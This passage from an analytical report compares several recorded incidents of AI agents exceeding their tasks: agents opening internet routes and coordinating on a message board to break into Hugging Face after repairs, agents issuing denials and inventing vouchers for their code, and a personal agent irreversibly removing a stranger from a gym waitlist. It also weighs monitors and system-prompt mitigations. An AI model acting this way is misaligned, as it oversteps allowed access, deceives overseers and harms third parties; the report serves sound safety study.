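It is less certain which agents were responsible. Transluce connects two of the three episodes to the OpenAI agents based on shared targets, tactics and timing. It saw the same escalation as early as March 6, which it says is "consistent with, but does not prove" learning across training runs. Such learning would fit OpenAI's finding that probing rose during training. But the records cover only traffic that passed through one scanning service, so they can't show how many agents had a download fail and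 tried nothing further.

### Blocked tasks, search and who stepped in

The table compares the four records.

| Record | Blocked task | Search before the breach | Response to a block | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Usually an unsolved task | Yes, by agents that opened routes and by many that joined | New internet route and message board after the repairs; some agents waited after the final lockout | Probably an outside process that ended many runs, then Hugging Face |
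| AISI's incident | In some runs, because of a faulty prompt | Yes, for projects and people to target | Denials, edited posts, a possible new identity | A maintainer, then AISI's security team |
| Anthropic's July cases | Target hard or impossible to reach in two of three | Yes, but the task called for it | Other targets; other ways to get an account | The model itself in one run; nobody noticed most of the others at the time |
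| Transluce's cases | Ordinary retrieval failed | Yes, soon after the failure | Same file from another server in one case | Nobody is known to have stepped in; the probes failed |

Every record includes a blocked task, but a blocked task is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to search. Agents in some of AISI's runs searched even though they had a permitted solution. About 22 percent of ExploitGym's tasks were unsolved, so if OpenAI spread 20,000 runs evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 agents had an unsolved one. The 1,200 agents on the board would be at most 27 percent of those 4,400. Some of the rest may have searched without finding the board, but others probably kept working or gave up.

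How agents respond when they are blocked is the best evidence of whether they seek opportunities, but it is also the most mixed. The agents that reached the internet on July 8 and the agent that invented people to vouch for its code found ways around an obstacle, while some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out did nothing. This difference supports calling an agent opportunity-seeking only under stated conditions. One condition may be having other agents to work with, since the attack's main coordinators had stopped running the day before the lockout.

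The agents seldom ended an episode on their own. Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI, the agents' developer, did. It disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to it until July 20, after a separate alert about activity inside its own network. When Anthropic reviewed its transcripts, neither of the two affected organizations it could reach had detected anything. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

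### A hundredfold drop with several possible causes

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. That prompt, which contains OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, encourages it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Research tests normally use a shorter, more generic prompt.

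The drop is so large that something in the production setup very probably works. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software harness together, so it can't tell which change caused the drop. Suppose attacks fell from 40 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. The new instructions might account for the whole drop, the instructions and the harness might each have cut the rate tenfold, or the instructions might work only with the new harness. To find out, OpenAI would need to test four versions: the old setup, the new instructions alone, the new harness alone, and both. Its report is also somewhat unclear about which harness it used, since one passage names ChatGPT and another names Codex, its coding tool.

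OpenAI gives only the relative change, so the 40 percent is an invented figure. A hundredfold drop from 40 percent would still leave 4 attacks in every 1,000 runs, or about 80 in 20,000. That might be too many, because one successful agent can open a route for hundreds of others.

The result also doesn't show whether the model stopped looking for loopholes or kept looking but declined to use the ones it found. A model that kept looking would be safer than before, but it might exploit them again under a different prompt.

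Lemieux and Abouzeid raise the same objection about bundles to Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were more signs that nobody had authorized the attack. That change was narrower than OpenAI's, but like OpenAI, Anthropic tested its change in only one context.

OpenAI also ran a separate reviewing model over recorded runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. But a recording can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, and agents of the same kind soon found another way after the repairs of early July.

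### Cases that somebody noticed

The public knows about these incidents because someone detected them and chose to disclose them. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and still missed an incident that was six months old. AISI found its agents because they caused unusual network traffic. An agent that caused less of it would have been easier to miss, so the known cases probably overrepresent agents that searched widely and left many traces, compared with those that used one convenient loophole and went back to work.

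Developers had also switched off safeguards in the cybersecurity tests to measure the most the models could do. AISI stresses that its conditions don't reflect how companies release their models. But the behavior also occurs outside such tests. Lu and Bengio describe a report from ABC News in Australia about a man who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. When the man asked it to undo this, it couldn't. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but this agent had a modest task and no instruction to attack anything.

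These records mostly lack rates. AISI's 122 runs give the clearest denominator. Anthropic's six break-ins are a tiny share of 141,006 runs, but many of those runs may never have had both an open connection and a target that the model couldn't reach. The public has only a rough total of runs for the Hugging Face case and a set of transcripts that investigators selected because the agents had used the board. OpenAI, which has reviewed millions of runs, could draw a random sample of ExploitGym runs with unsolved tasks and count how many agents searched for another way, how many reported that the task was impossible, and how many kept working on it.
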